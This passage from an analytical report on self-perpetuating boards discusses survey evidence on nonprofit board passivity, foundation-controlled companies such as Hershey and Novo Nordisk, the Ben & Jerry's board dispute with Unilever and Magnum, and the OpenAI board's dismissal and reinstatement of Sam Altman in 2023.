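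Only 52 per cent of respondents described their boards as very active in financial oversight, and the same share said so of setting policy. Fewer than half said this of planning, and fewer than a third said it of monitoring the organisation's programmes. About a quarter of boards did not check at least every two years whether the organisation was achieving its mission. Boards paid even less attention to their own performance, which 45 per cent were not even "somewhat active" in monitoring. This is a serious gap where only the board can replace a director.

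About a fifth of the charities had bought or rented something from one of their directors, or from a company connected to one, in the previous two years. Among charities spending more than $10 million a year, the share was over 40 per cent. Such deals are legal if the director discloses the interest and the deal serves the charity, and about half of the charities that made them said they had paid less than the market price. But 40 per cent of the charities that made such deals had no written policy on conflicts of interest. Small charities often had other directors review a deal even without a written policy, but large charities often skipped this review despite having one.

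Some of those figures have probably improved. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to deter fraud in listed companies. Most of it did not apply to nonprofits, yet almost half of the surveyed organisations with a conflict policy had written or revised it since then. The IRS added its governance questions to Form 990 after the survey, and Ostrower suspects that a repeat survey would find such policies more widespread. Unelected boards seem to respond to scandal and publicity, at least by adopting policies.

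Recruitment was difficult for 70 per cent of the organisations and very difficult for 20 per cent. On the average board, 86 per cent of members were white and non-Hispanic. What a board looked for in new directors also went along with how active it was:

| What the board stressed in recruiting | Roles in which it was more active | Roles in which it was less active |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to give time | Nearly all | None reported |
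| Financial skills | Financial oversight, planning, monitoring programmes, evaluating the chief executive | None reported |
| Fundraising ability | Fundraising, community relations, educating the public | Monitoring programmes, setting policy |
| Friendship with current directors | None reported | Many |

The third row complicates the case for filling boards with donors. Generous donors are not always good fundraisers, but a charity looking for money will often recruit both, and the boards that stressed fundraising did less of the checking that Fama and Jensen expected of donors. There was more support for their warning about managers, since boards on which the chief executive had a vote were less active in several roles and not more active in any.

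None of this establishes causation. Recruiting friends may make a board passive, or a passive board may recruit friends because it struggles to attract anyone else. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first, even with statistical controls for size or income. The organisations also rated their own boards, and the 59 per cent that did not reply may differ from those that did. The survey is much better evidence that inactive boards are common than it is about how to fix them.

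### Accounts from inside the boardroom

In the smaller interview study described earlier, most directors thought they answered only to their own board or to nobody. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that just three of the 12 boards had members who could name a common group they served. All three surveyed their clients, invited clients, staff or volunteers to board meetings, and used what they heard in planning and budgeting. A board can evidently make itself somewhat accountable without giving anyone a vote, but it can also end these practices at any time.

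Karnofsky sat on five nonprofit boards when he wrote *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, including that of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. He sums up the position of directors as "great power, low engagement, unclear responsibility, no accountability". Most directors have other jobs, meet every few months and may know almost nothing about the organisation they control. When he asked prospective directors how they would judge a chief executive or decide whether a colleague should go, they tended to say they didn't know and ask what he thought. He was not sure he had ever seen a board with a regular process for reviewing each of its members.

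His main test for a director is whether that person would get the chief executive replaced when, and only when, the mission required it. Directors should also choose their own colleagues without deferring to the chief executive, and scrutinise any plan to move a large part of the charity's assets, roughly a third or more, to an organisation the board does not control. The rest of the time they should mostly stay out of the way, so a director may go along with the chief executive for years and then have to oppose them.

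Karnofsky names no organisations, so readers cannot check his examples, and many of the boards he knew were at charities that Open Philanthropy funded. He has no experience of company boards and guesses that they are about half as strange. He does not claim that a better structure exists. His account matches the survey on some points, such as the neglect of self-review, but not on board size. He would rarely go above ten directors, whereas Ostrower found that larger boards were at least as active as smaller ones.

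### Whether a vote would change anything

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of self-perpetuation would be to compare member-elected and self-electing boards at similar charities, or to follow a charity as it switches from one to the other. Dent instead compares charities with companies, and Ostrower's paper does not report results separately for elected boards.

Such a change can happen quietly. In *Who's in charge?*, Nordberg (2019) recalls his first day as chair of a British charity with about a thousand staff. Several former trustees were still legal members of the charity, which entitled them to an annual report and an invitation to an annual meeting. New rules would let the board abolish the meeting if the trustees were the only members, so the board had to decide whether to ask the others to stand down. Nordberg, a scholar of corporate governance, learned that few charities seemed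 to have any members besides their trustees. He found it uncomfortable to be accountable only to colleagues who were looking to him for guidance.

Keeping those members might not have made much difference. Ostrower notes that even where members elect the board, the sitting directors may choose the candidates. Voters can also lose interest. Fama and Jensen cite two American savings associations whose annual meetings drew four depositors in total over more than a decade. They thought the depositors had more power through withdrawing their money than through voting. A charity's donors can only stop giving, which matters little to a board supported by a large endowment or a profitable company.

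## Charities and mission boards that control companies, 2000–2026

A charity that controls a profitable company has little need for donors, and its directors have power over a business in which other people may have invested. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg argue that charities want this control either for income or for a mission. They think outside investors are a much greater threat to a mission than to income.

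### Income or mission

Nonprofit foundations control Rolex, Ikea and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk mainly for the income, which they spend on charitable work. Eldar and Ørberg call such a company, which competes like any other, an "income-generating for-profit". A strong brand or a patented medicine keeps earning in a recession, when ordinary investments lose value and donations decline. The main risk is that the profits never reach the foundation's beneficiaries, either because managers reinvest them or because the foundation's directors become absorbed in running the business.

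Other nonprofits control a company because they care about what it does. Eldar and Ørberg's examples of these "socially oriented for-profits" include firms that employ people who struggle to find work, firms that buy from poor farmers, and OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit uses its control to stop investors from rewriting the company's purpose and to check that managers follow it. The risk is that the business grows while managers neglect the mission. Patagonia, the clothing company, combines both arrangements. One nonprofit receives the profits for environmental causes, while a separate trust holds the votes and oversees how the company makes its clothes.

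Suppose a nonprofit owns 60 per cent of a company, investors own the rest, and a new product would earn $100 million. If the nonprofit only wants income, cancelling the product would cost it $60 million and the investors $40 million, so both want to go ahead. If the product would damage the nonprofit's mission, its directors may be willing to give up $60 million to cancel it. The investors would lose $40 million and get nothing they value in return.

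Investors who can't outvote a controlling nonprofit can still put pressure on it by making large gifts to it or withholding capital that the company needs. Eldar and Ørberg think OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's money explains why its board gave way in 2023. They would require a nonprofit's directors to be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the company. US law focuses more on founders and large donors. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one donor or a small group, pays a tax of up to 200 per cent if it holds more than a fifth of a business and fails to sell the excess in time. One exception lets it own a company outright if the company pays it all its net operating income, which rules out outside investors. Public charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit, face few such limits.

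Hwang and Lund, the legal scholars who defended purpose as a partial substitute for shareholders, argue in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that "purpose drives profit" in a nonprofit, whether it provides higher education or cheap modular furniture. Eldar and Ørberg reply that companies such as Ikea maximise their cash flows much as their competitors do. One test would be whether Ikea keeps prices low when it could profitably raise them.

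### Hershey and the price of keeping control

The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, is an income company in this sense. The Milton Hershey School Trust controls it for the benefit of a school for needy children. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they would sell the controlling stake and spread the money across other investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them, arguing that a sale would harm the local community. He obtained a preliminary injunction, which blocked the sale while the case continued, and in September the trustees dropped the plan.

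Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used the episode to estimate what the Trust's control had been costing. They ran an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. The difference, called the abnormal return, estimates how much the news changed investors' view of the company's value.

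Klick and Sitkoff report that Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the trustees' plan to sell the company, then fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. Abnormal returns were more than 25 per cent on the announcement and almost minus 12 per cent on the cancellation, according to Harvard Law School's *When Sweet Charity Became Bittersweet*. The cancellation had a smaller effect, probably because the lawsuit had already made investors doubt that a sale would happen.

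Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholders' wealth and preserved about $850 million in agency costs at the Trust. Agency costs are the losses people suffer when those who manage property for them do not act in their best interests. On this view, the attorney general left the schoolchildren with a less valuable and riskier investment than they could have had.

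Buyers usually pay extra for control of any company, so the price rise does not prove that Hershey was badly run. Some of a buyer's expected gains might also have come from cutting jobs in the town, at the expense of people who owned no shares. Klick and Sitkoff conclude that blocking the sale reduced welfare overall, but share prices alone are not enough to establish that. They do show that control of Hershey was worth money even though the Trust and the other shareholders both wanted profits. Ordinary shareholders can accept a premium when a buyer offers one, but a trust that never sells forgoes it, and nobody learns how large it would have been.

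In the Hershey case, the trustees were willing to sell, but the attorney general stopped them. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*, which is sharply critical of him, quotes his argument that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts". It also accepts that a trustee could reasonably have decided either way. His argument let him weigh the town's interests alongside the school's. California's attorney general had made a similar mistake in *Holt*. Both officials asked what was good for the public when the charity had a narrower purpose.

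In a separate case, a court held that the school's alumni association had no standing to challenge the Trust's board, so former pupils could not act as a check either. Capital Research Center, a watchdog group, quotes the court's view that the Trust's terms did not provide for a "shadow board" of graduates.

### Danish enterprise foundations

Danish law treats an arrangement like Hershey's as normal. It expressly permits enterprise foundations, which are nonprofits that hold a controlling stake in a business. Carlsberg, the brewer, has one. Such a foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it, and nobody can take over the company while the foundation keeps its votes. The foundation's board uses those votes to choose the company's directors. Eldar and Ørberg identify two main legal requirements in countries with such foundations: the company must provide a reasonable income, and the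 foundation must spend a reasonable amount on its causes. A public authority supervises the foundations.

Eldar and Ørberg cite a 2021 study by Henry Hansmann, who developed the contract failure theory, and the Danish economist Steen Thomsen for the finding that Danish foundation-owned companies perform strongly compared with ordinary investor-owned ones. Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because the people in control own none of the profits and because a foundation that wants to keep control can't easily raise capital by selling shares. The comparison is hard to interpret because founders choose which companies to give away, and they are more likely to give a foundation a thriving company than a failing one.

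In a 2013 working paper, Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better where the foundation's board was more distant from the company's managers. This is a correlation, but it fits Fama and Jensen's argument that different people should run a business and check its results.

A foundation can act forcefully towards a company it controls, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. It has about 28 per cent of Novo Nordisk's shares but about 77 per cent of the votes. By that autumn, the company had lost ground to the American firm Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had more than halved from its peak. The Foundation wanted a bigger and faster change of directors than the company's board did. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. The Foundation's own chair,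 Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, took over as the company's chair in November.

The other shareholders owned most of the company but could not have blocked this. They also wanted sales to recover, though, so the disagreement was about how to make money, not how much of it to give up. The Foundation behaved much as an impatient majority shareholder would. This is some evidence that boards without owners need not be passive, at least when a falling share price makes the problem obvious.

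Critics of OpenAI have used Novo Nordisk as a model. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) contrasts the Novo Nordisk Foundation's "fully independent board" with the OpenAI Foundation's, which shares all but one of its directors with the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is more separate from its company than that, but "fully independent" overstates it, since by then one person chaired both. If Hansmann and Thomsen are right about the value of distance between a foundation and its company, the shared chair made Novo Nordisk a slightly worse model.

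### The board Unilever agreed to

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company, had a self-perpetuating board although it was not a charity. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in 1978 and ran it with progressive causes in mind. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. In 2000 Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the whole company and, to get the deal, accepted a board it did not control.

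Fried and Reiter set out the terms. The board had 11 seats, of which Unilever filled two. Nine belonged to independent directors, who elected one another by majority vote, and an independent director could lose a seat only at the request of a majority of them. Contracts between the companies and the new corporate documents divided the powers:

| Matter | Who had the power |
|---|---|
| Finance and operations | Unilever, through the chief executive |
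| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Social mission | The board, working with the chief executive |
| Use of the brand | The board could block uses it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
| Corporate giving | The board |
| Independent directors' seats | The independent directors |

The directors could raise many objections but had little power to carry out decisions, because every employee ultimately reported to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen. The arrangement still lasted two decades without open conflict. The board says it saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 by telling Unilever that closing the factory would violate the social mission.

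### The dispute over Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, including in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted the promise included and publicly disowned it.

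More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone had $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names, so he no longer needed his licence renewed.

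The board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees voting against, according to Fortune (2022). The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million, in two instalments, to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on direct support for the farmers. Unilever then rejected Mittal's choice of groups, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. The board sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and public statements and had broken its promise about the almonds. Unilever denied the claims.

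### New rules for the directors

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. That December, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. Mittal, the board's chair, had joined in 2008, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026), so she and two others had to leave. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, only two of the eight directors remained, both linked to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

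The rule that only independent directors could remove an independent director remained, but Magnum had changed who was eligible to be one. At OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, the original bylaws let the directors amend them. The former Ben & Jerry's directors expanded their lawsuit in early 2026 to challenge Magnum's new rules, and one question in the case is whether Magnum had the right to make them. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company had funded, also joined the case (McQuiston 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). Unilever had cut off the foundation's funding in 2025 in a dispute over an audit.

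On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The former directors may still challenge the eligibility rules, and the claims about unpaid money can proceed.

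The ruling exposes a weakness in the 2000 deal. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order against breaches, but someone has to sue in the company's name. The owner appoints the chief executive, and the defence had argued that only the chief executive could do so, as ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026) reported. Directors of a California charity could have sued even if the majority objected, as in *Holt*, but the directors of Ben & Jerry's had only the rights their contract gave them.

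Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the Foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had added the directors improperly. A company spokeswoman said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The three have worked on civil rights, economic equity and free speech, according to Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*, so they may well share many of the old board's views. But their seats came open because the owner had rewritten the rules, and they have reason to think it could do so again.

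In counterclaims on 4 September, Magnum accused Mittal of breaching her fiduciary duties, putting friends on the board and steering about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit that she founded. Mittal's lawyer called this part of a campaign to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing for defamation. The accusations remain disputed, but recruiting friends is a real weakness of boards that choose their own members. In Ostrower's survey, boards that recruited friends were less active in many of their roles.

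### Fried and Reiter's "double trouble"

Critics of mission boards usually argue that investors will wear them down. Fried and Reiter add that "mission guardians", their term for self-appointed people with the power to override investors, may intervene so much that they harm both the investors and the mission. They call this "double trouble" and say it happened at Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever was harmed and the ice cream stayed on sale in Israel.

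Their evidence that investors suffered is mixed. The states' decisions to sell followed directly from the announcement. Fried and Reiter also cite a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value, but they acknowledge that the company released disappointing results around the same time. The headline of one news report they cite for the fall attributes it to commodity prices. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, but the headline of another source they cite links it to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. An event study like the one on Hershey might have helped to separate these causes, but they do not offer one.

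The claim about the mission also conflicts with Fried and Reiter's own reading of the 2000 agreement. They argue that it protected a "historical social mission" of sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to certain farming methods, and that taking a side on Israel was outside that mission. If so, failing to get the ice cream out of Israel did not defeat the mission the board existed to protect. They avoid the contradiction by judging the directors against the mission as the directors saw it. That is a fair test of competence, but a weaker test of whether the structure protected what Cohen and Greenfield had wanted to preserve.

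Unilever wanted to stay in Israel, so without the board Zinger would probably have kept selling under a renewed licence. The directors' campaign made his position permanent, which was a real setback for them, but it did not prolong sales that would otherwise have ended. In the board's favour, the directors also won money for Palestinian farmers and may have saved a factory in earlier years.

The same events support Eldar and Ørberg's worry that investors will override the mission. Unilever employed the staff, controlled the money and found a way to keep the product on sale, and its successor then changed the rules for the directors. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. If so, the trouble came from giving the board enough authority to start a dispute with Unilever but not enough to win it. A board with full control, or one with only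 an advisory role, might have caused less damage.

Fried and Reiter find only three companies that meet their definition: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey because those foundations' missions fit well with investors' interests, and Patagonia because it has no investors. The exclusions are reasonable, but they leave too few cases to estimate how often such boards fail. A count in 2020 would have listed Ben & Jerry's as a success. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. Fried discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers. This is a reason to check their account against others, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

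The cases show that double trouble is possible, and investors considering shares in such a company should take it seriously. Fried and Reiter suggest letting a large majority of shareholders dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's investor override does, though they admit that this would make the guardians less able to protect the public. They add that guardians at one or two AI companies may achieve little anyway, because competitors will do whatever those companies refuse to do. Their other example of double trouble is OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Unlike the directors at Ben & Jerry's, they had formal control of the whole company.

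## OpenAI's first board and the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2015–2024

When OpenAI began in December 2015, its directors had full control and no investors to answer to. The founders announced that they and other backers meant to put $1 billion into AI research over time and publish the results. Altman told a reporter that month that OpenAI could pursue whatever path it thought best, because "it's not like we have a duty to shareholders." *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) also quotes an early email in which he proposed that five people govern the organisation and wrote that "the 5 of us would decide" when it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world. At first Altman and Musk were the only directors, and Altman admitted he had "very little" experience of nonprofits.

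### A company inside a charity

Musk's financial support ended when he left the board in 2018. Training larger AI models took more computing power than OpenAI could buy with donations, so in March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give staff a financial stake (OpenAI, 2019). Under what OpenAI called a "capped-profit" structure, first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors could expect a lower multiple. The nonprofit would own anything beyond these limits. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable.

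The nonprofit kept control through a chain of companies. It wholly owned a small company that, as general partner of OpenAI LP, had the power to run the business. Investors and employees were limited partners, who shared in the returns but had no say in management. The same small company managed a further subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft invested. Aprill and colleagues infer from the nonprofit's tax filings that its own stake in that subsidiary was 50 per cent or less. The nonprofit's control came from its right to manage, which every investor had accepted in writing, and did not depend on the size of its stake.

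Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later committed up to $13 billion, much of it as cloud computing. Fried and Reiter give its stake as 49 per cent, while Fan and Nguyen say it was entitled to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered part of its investment. Microsoft had no seat on the board. Its licences did not cover artificial general intelligence, and the nonprofit's directors would decide when OpenAI had achieved it.

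OpenAI warned investors in its operating agreement that the company might never make a profit and that they should view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play in a world with artificial general intelligence. The duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Fried and Reiter write that the 2019 restructuring dropped the phrase "unconstrained by the need to generate financial return" from OpenAI's mission, but Aprill and colleagues quote almost the same words from the nonprofit's 2021 tax return.

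### From nine directors to six

The board had eight members in March 2019, one more than the original bylaws allowed, so the directors had presumably changed the limit. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Reid Hoffman, an investor; Shivon Zilis; and Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*.

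Karnofsky left in 2021. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, joined the same year. Loeber suggests in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that Karnofsky chose Toner for his seat. This is an inference from their ties to Open Philanthropy, but bylaws like OpenAI's would have permitted such a choice.

Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all left in 2023. Hoffman wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies, and Hurd ran briefly for president. The board did not replace any of them before November, so it then had three executives and three outsiders. Its original bylaws required a majority of all the directors to remove one of them. If that rule still applied, the votes worked like this:

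| Board | Directors | Votes needed | Votes for removing Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, before the three departures | 9 | 5 | 4, unless one of the three agreed |
| 16 November 2023 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| The same board, had Sutskever backed Altman | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 November 2023, after Sutskever changed sides | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The departures made the dismissal possible but not certain. The three outsiders needed the vote of one of the executives to act, and a three–three split would also have prevented either side from electing a seventh director to break the tie. The smaller board after the dismissal mattered most for what followed. Removing Altman and Brockman left four directors, so even when Sutskever changed his mind, the other three still had a majority.

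### Five days in November 2023

Altman had described the board's power over him as a safeguard, saying in a June 2023 interview, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, Guest and Meaker, 2023). On 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever voted on a video call to dismiss him and to remove Brockman from the board. The three outsiders had trusted the people around them so little that they had wondered whether Sutskever was testing their loyalty on Altman's behalf, according to *Trial by Fire*, a Futurism article about a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

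The directors told Altman at noon on Friday that he was dismissed. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's ability to do its job. The statement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his board seat but could keep his job at the company. He resigned that day. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

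By Saturday, Microsoft was pressing privately for Altman's return, and so were other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. They had no vote, but Fortune (2023) reported that they could withhold future funding and, in Microsoft's case, the computing power that ran OpenAI's products. Some investors also explored legal action, though they had signed agreements putting the mission ahead of their returns.

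OpenAI's senior managers joined the campaign. Fried and Reiter report that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. This was a defensible position for a charity, because closing a subsidiary might sometimes serve its purpose. But it was a disastrous answer to give several hundred people who were about to lose their jobs and shares, and the staff soon repeated it in their letter as evidence against the board.

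On Sunday the directors agreed in principle to step down and vetted possible successors, according to Fortune (2023). That night they instead replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them.

This offer made a threat to resign more credible. An employee who leaves alone loses a job and may achieve nothing, but OpenAI's staff could now move together to a company with ample computing power and continue similar work. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to do so unless the directors resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted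 his part in the dismissal.

### How the new directors got their seats

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

The rules for electing directors had not changed, but the directors were chosen through a negotiation with people who had no vote. The employees had asked for Taylor and Hurd in their letter, and Taylor joined the board. In his message to the staff, which OpenAI published with Taylor's, Altman thanked the departing directors for helping to find a solution, and Taylor and Summers for putting their lives on hold during the crisis.

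In return, the old board initially kept Altman and Brockman off the new board and won its promise of an independent review of what had happened. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Writing weeks after the deal, Aprill and colleagues presumed that Taylor and Summers were friendlier to Altman than the directors who left, and doubted whether the new board could or would put the charitable purpose first.

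In March 2024 the three directors elected three more: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman also rejoined the board. Within four months of his dismissal, the board was again self-perpetuating in practice, and he could vote on its future members.

### The review and the later accounts

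Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review. They hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately, and that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

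WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted "within its broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because the bylaws let the board dismiss an officer without cause, and effective supervision can require a board to act before it has no choice. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the summary omitted what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust. The committee was also created under the deal that brought Altman back, so its conclusion that he was the right leader should be treated with caution. It had less reason to favour the old board, so the finding that the directors described their reasons accurately carries more weight.

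Toner gave a similar explanation within two weeks of the dismissal, saying the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not about slowing its work. In a May 2024 interview, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). According to Lawler, a journalist at The Verge, she defended the secrecy by saying the directors saw no way to replace Altman except by going behind his back. In May 2026, she testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

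McCauley's recorded testimony at the same trial supported this account. She had thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but it depended on managers keeping the board informed. According to Piedmont Exedra, she spoke of complaints from senior leaders, lies and resistance to oversight, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Altman said in January 2024 that the dismissal had left him "super confused" and "super caught off guard". Jurors saw texts from the days after it in which he asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad" and she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). The texts are consistent with his claim that he was surprised, but they do not show whether the directors' complaint about his candour was justified, because a removal planned in secret would have surprised him either way.

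The safety and trust questions are more closely connected than WilmerHale's summary suggests. Press reports traced part of the conflict to a paper that Toner had co-written in October 2023. It described how ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to hurry or bypass safety reviews, and Altman objected to its criticism of OpenAI. Part-time directors can judge whether a powerful technology is safe only if the people building it tell them the truth, and McCauley testified that "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Trust therefore mattered to safety even if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous.

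### Whether the board's control was empty

Many scholars concluded that the board's legal power had been worth little, because staff and capital could leave. Fried and Reiter cite three of them. Roberto Tallarita wrote in December 2023 that even creative governance would "struggle to tame the profit motive" while AI companies needed so much cash. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees with shares "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the mission, and suggests that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir argue that directors appointed to represent the public usually lack shareholder support or financial leverage, so their influence is "largely symbolic".

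The events fit this argument well. Three directors had the votes to hold out indefinitely, but they gave up anyway. A nonprofit can own the right to manage a company, but it can't make anyone work there. Most of OpenAI's value came from its researchers and its access to Microsoft's computers, and it could have lost both within weeks. The staff also had a financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI had been seeking a valuation of up to $90 billion in a sale of existing shares, and Aprill and colleagues think the letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to benefit.

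Not everyone signed for money, though. According to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her reasons may not be typical of the 747 people who signed, but they show how someone could support the threat without wanting to carry it out.

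The board's power was more than symbolic. The directors removed Altman, then used their remaining votes to keep him off the board for almost four months and obtain a review. An adviser with no legal power would have achieved neither of those two concessions. But the directors could not keep the company running without him, and doing so depended partly on whether anyone agreed with them.

### Whether the board did too much

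Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that the directors had so much power that they almost wiped out the investors, and then defeated their own aim. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and researchers Fried and Reiter consider the most safety-minded, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors appointed by people with money at stake would have caused such a crisis.

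The five days between Altman's dismissal and his return put investors at real risk, but lasting damage is hard to find. Altman told staff on his return that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers. By February 2024 the company had completed a deal valuing it at $80 billion or more, and by October it was worth $157 billion.

Whether the directors defeated their aim depends on what it was. If they wanted a safer company, the later departures count against them, provided the dismissal caused them. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway after quarrelling with Altman. If the directors wanted a chief executive they could supervise, they failed more directly, since he returned under a new board that had seen its predecessors lose. The new board did add a whistleblower hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. A hotline gives directors another source of information, which would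 have helped with the old board's main complaint. Directors still have to be willing to act on what they hear.

Fried and Reiter admit that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. Their comparison with ordinary directors is also incomplete, because investors' representatives might well have kept a chief executive who was making them rich. If he was misleading them, keeping him would have avoided a crisis but left that problem in place.

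### Whether the board failed to explain itself

Aprill and colleagues view the board more favourably. They argue that, if the press reports were right, the directors were fulfilling their duty by asking whether Altman was running the company for its charitable purpose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, agreed that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. On this view, the board made a sound decision but handled it poorly. The employees complained that the directors had never provided written evidence despite many requests, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, describes the board's failure to persuade executives and staff.

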